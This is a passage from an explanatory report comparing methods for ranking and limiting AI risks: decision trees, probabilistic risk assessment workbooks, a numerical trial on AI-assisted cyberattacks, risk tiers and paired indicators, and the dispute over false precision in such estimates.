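This prevents a good detection score from offsetting the severity of a deadly failure, but copying the table unchanged for AI would be risky. A failure rated 1 for occurrence gets a low priority even if its severity is 10. That rating is meant for failures that engineers have effectively designed out of a car. An AI developer might give a 1 to a biological attack only because none has happened.

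Security teams use a decision tree called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which Carnegie Mellon University developed as an alternative to ranking software flaws by severity score. In the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's version, an analyst asks whether attackers are already exploiting a flaw, whether they can automate the attack, how much control it gives them, and how much damage it could do to essential services and the public. The answers lead to one of four decisions, ranging from watching the flaw to fixing it as soon as possible.

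The analyst can explain the decision by reading out the answers. But with only four possible outcomes, many flaws end up in the same group, so a team with more urgent flaws than engineers still needs a way to choose which flaws to work on first. The people who design the tree also make value judgments when they decide which answers lead to which action.

A small AI developer could write its own decision tree in an afternoon. The first question might be whether a risk could plausibly kill 10,000 people. If so, the next would be whether anyone has tested the model for the abilities that risk requires. If nobody has, the developer would test for them before release. At this stage, the developer would treat the weapon and escape the same way, despite their different scores.

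### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

Nuclear engineers use a step-by-step method called probabilistic risk assessment. The 0.05% in the middle of the weapon's range could come from multiplying a 50% chance that the model has the necessary ability, a 1% chance that someone then tries to misuse it, and a 10% chance that the attempt succeeds. A critic can dispute any of these three numbers more easily than a likelihood rating of 2.

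*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a workbook for developers, evaluators and regulators. Assessors first do the kind of systematic hazard search that Jackson and colleagues describe. They then place each scenario in one of six severity bands, from at least one death to at least 500 million, and in a likelihood band that usually covers a factor of ten. A table converts the two bands into a risk level from 0 to 9.

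The table follows expected harm much more closely than multiplying the band numbers does. A 1 in 100 chance of killing 700 people gets level 6, and so does a 1 in 100 million chance of killing 500 million. The expected deaths are 7 and 5. Multiplication would score the first at 21 and the second at 6.

The levels still hide some large differences. In the middle of their ranges, escape and lost records would both get level 4, although the expected harm from escape is 75 times that from lost records. The published scales also seem to contain mistakes. The fourth severity band starts at $40 billion, but the pattern of the lower bands suggests $400 billion, so a $100 billion loss could belong in either of two bands. The fifth band starts at 15,000 people out of work for a year, while the less severe fourth band starts at 12 million. No likelihood band covers probabilities between 1 in 100 million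 and 1 in a trillion.

When several scenarios concern the same part of a system, the workbook reports the highest level instead of the average, so that minor scenarios can't dilute a serious one. Assessors who disagree compare their reasoning, and the team then uses the highest estimate that remains. Using the highest value guards against complacency, but it also favors overestimates, and a team that writes more scenarios will tend to report a higher maximum. Two systems' scores are therefore comparable only if the teams put in similar effort. The workbook helps with this comparison by recording which of eleven levels of depth the team used.

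Wisakanto and colleagues say that a full assessment takes substantial expertise and may be too slow for urgent decisions. The version they describe was still in its first user tests.

### A numerical trial on cyberattacks

The most detailed numerical trial so far comes from Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They built models of nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model multiplies four quantities:

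Yearly harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Modest effects compound in a formula like this. If AI raised each of the four factors by 20%, the yearly harm would more than double, since 1.2⁴ is about 2.07.

To connect the formula to AI, the team used two public tests of hacking ability. Experts estimated how each quantity would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve a particular test problem. For one scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized firms, each expert made 50 estimates in each of two rounds. The team approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. For the other scenarios, the team had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different experts, and a human specialist looked for implausible answers.

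The best AI systems of October 2025 raised the estimated harm in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in phishing. None of the four quantities was the main cause of the increase in all seven. A company that defended only against more frequent attacks, for example, would have left much of the added harm unaddressed.

The estimated harm fell for espionage and for ransomware against large firms. The simulated experts thought that AI tools might get in skilled attackers' way, but the fall also came partly from how they stated their uncertainty. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the average of each estimate is:

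Average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

Suppose the estimate without AI is 1 to 30 attacks, most likely 2, which gives an average of 6.5. With AI, the simulated expert's estimate is 1 to 5, most likely 3, which gives an average of 3. The most likely number has risen by half, but the average has fallen by more than half because the top of the range has dropped from 30 to 5. A reviewer who finds a surprising fall in a simulated risk should check the ranges before crediting a safeguard.

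The human and simulated experts also disagreed. For ransomware against smaller firms, their probability estimates differed by 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The humans' estimates of the increase in total harm were much larger, in places more than ten times as large. Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

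*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, aims to extend the method to weapons, loss of control and manipulation. Most of its examples come from cyberattacks, which are easier to quantify. Estimates for the other three would have to rely even more on expert opinion.

### Risk tiers and paired indicators

A ranking shows which risks are highest, but not whether they are tolerable. Risk tiers deal with this by setting limits in advance. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) defines them as categories of expected harm, each with safeguards that a system in that category must have. If no safeguards can bring a system down to an acceptable tier, the developer shouldn't deploy it.

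As an illustration, they suggest that a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5% chance unacceptable. The register's range for cyberattack, 1% to 9%, includes both. A developer could use the bottom of the range to justify a release, so a tier system needs a rule for uncertain estimates, such as using the upper end.

When the uncertainty is too large for numbers, Caputo and colleagues would define tiers by scenarios, with a fully realized harmful scenario as the top tier and partial versions of it as lower tiers. If that isn't possible either, they would define tiers by what the model can do. Most developers' existing thresholds are defined this way, so on this view current practice is a fallback.

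Paired indicators consist of a key risk indicator, such as a test score that shows rising danger from a model, and a key control indicator, which shows whether a safeguard works well enough. If the risk indicator reaches a set level, the control indicator must reach its own set level too. A developer therefore can't offset a dangerous model with a generous rating for its filters, as it could if a formula multiplied all the scores together.

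The August 2025 version of METR's template has a rule of roughly this kind for a model that can succeed half the time at hacking problems that would take a typical expert eight hours. Before building such a model, a developer must have security that would stop most attackers from stealing it. Before releasing it, the developer must check the identity of anyone who uses its advanced hacking abilities. METR warns that the safeguards in its template may not be sufficient.

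The details of both halves matter. A model that solves these problems 40% of the time would fall below the threshold, but an attacker who makes five independent attempts would succeed at least once 92% of the time. An identity check is an action that a company can carry out badly, so a true control indicator would measure the result, for instance by requiring the checks to stop 95 of 100 impostors sent by an outside tester.

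### The dispute over false precision

Critics of numerical methods object that nobody can know the probability of an event that has never happened. A figure such as 0.13% for the weapon looks like a measurement, and a manager may remember it but forget the range around it. Adding detail to a model can make this worse. Jackson and colleagues, who held a workshop with 22 experts, point out that a model with 5 inputs has 10 pairs of inputs that might be related, while one with 10 inputs has 45. Most current models assume that the inputs are independent. Some workshop participants thought detailed models could give a false sense of accuracy where data are poor.

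Defenders reply that ratings contain the same guesses, only less visibly. An assessor who gives the weapon a likelihood of 2 has already placed it between 0.01% and 0.1%, and the formula treats that 2 as exact. Wisakanto and colleagues use bands that each cover a factor of ten so that assessors can give an order of magnitude without claiming to know more.

The trial on cyberattacks supports the defenders on one point. One of the nine experts gave an estimate with AI that was a third of the figure without it, apparently having overlooked the baseline. The team could spot this because both were numbers. On a five-point scale, the two figures might well have had the same rating.

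But the trial also supports a stronger criticism, that experts may not know how uncertain they are. Murray and colleagues checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their answers were further from the group's average. The correlation was 0.8 for one expert and only 0.08 for another. Ranges that are too narrow can make a simulation look more reliable than it is, and no range covers a route to harm that nobody has thought of.

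A developer dividing a budget mostly needs to rank safety measures correctly by how much they help. Jackson and colleagues suggest building several risk models on different assumptions and checking whether they agree on which measures help most, even if their dollar estimates are far apart. A developer deciding whether an AI model is safe enough to release needs to know the size of the risk, and risk models that agree on the ranking can all be wrong about the size. Numerical estimates with realistic uncertainty ranges are better than ratings for dividing a budget, but no current method is reliable enough to settle a release decision on its own.

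### Which method suits whom

A small team should probably use a decision tree or an action-priority table, with a separate rule for catastrophes. The team can change the ratings, change the rule and list the exclusions in an afternoon. It needs ranges only for the few risks whose place on the list affects a large part of the budget.

A leading developer has more resources, and its models can do more damage. It could use the probabilistic workbook to look for missing hazards and build numerical models where incident data exist, as with cyberattacks and scams. It would then use paired indicators to decide on releases, so that a safeguard has to pass its own test whatever the overall estimate is. The developer should also log the assumptions behind each estimate. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop generally thought that estimates should be updated when there is new evidence, such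 as a much more capable model or a new kind of attack, and not only on a fixed schedule.

A regulator has the strongest reason to use tiers, because it needs limits that apply to every company. Ziosi and colleagues observe that most existing AI standards address narrow systems and predate today's general-purpose models, so they are of limited help. The regulator should ask for ranges and judge them by their upper ends.

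A regulator must also add up the risks from all companies, because each company sees only part of the total. Caputo and colleagues stress that society accepts the risk from all developers together. If five companies each have an independent 0.05% chance a year of contributing to a biological attack, the chance that at least one of them does is about 0.25% a year. Each company would meet an annual limit of 0.1%, even though the public faced more than twice that risk.
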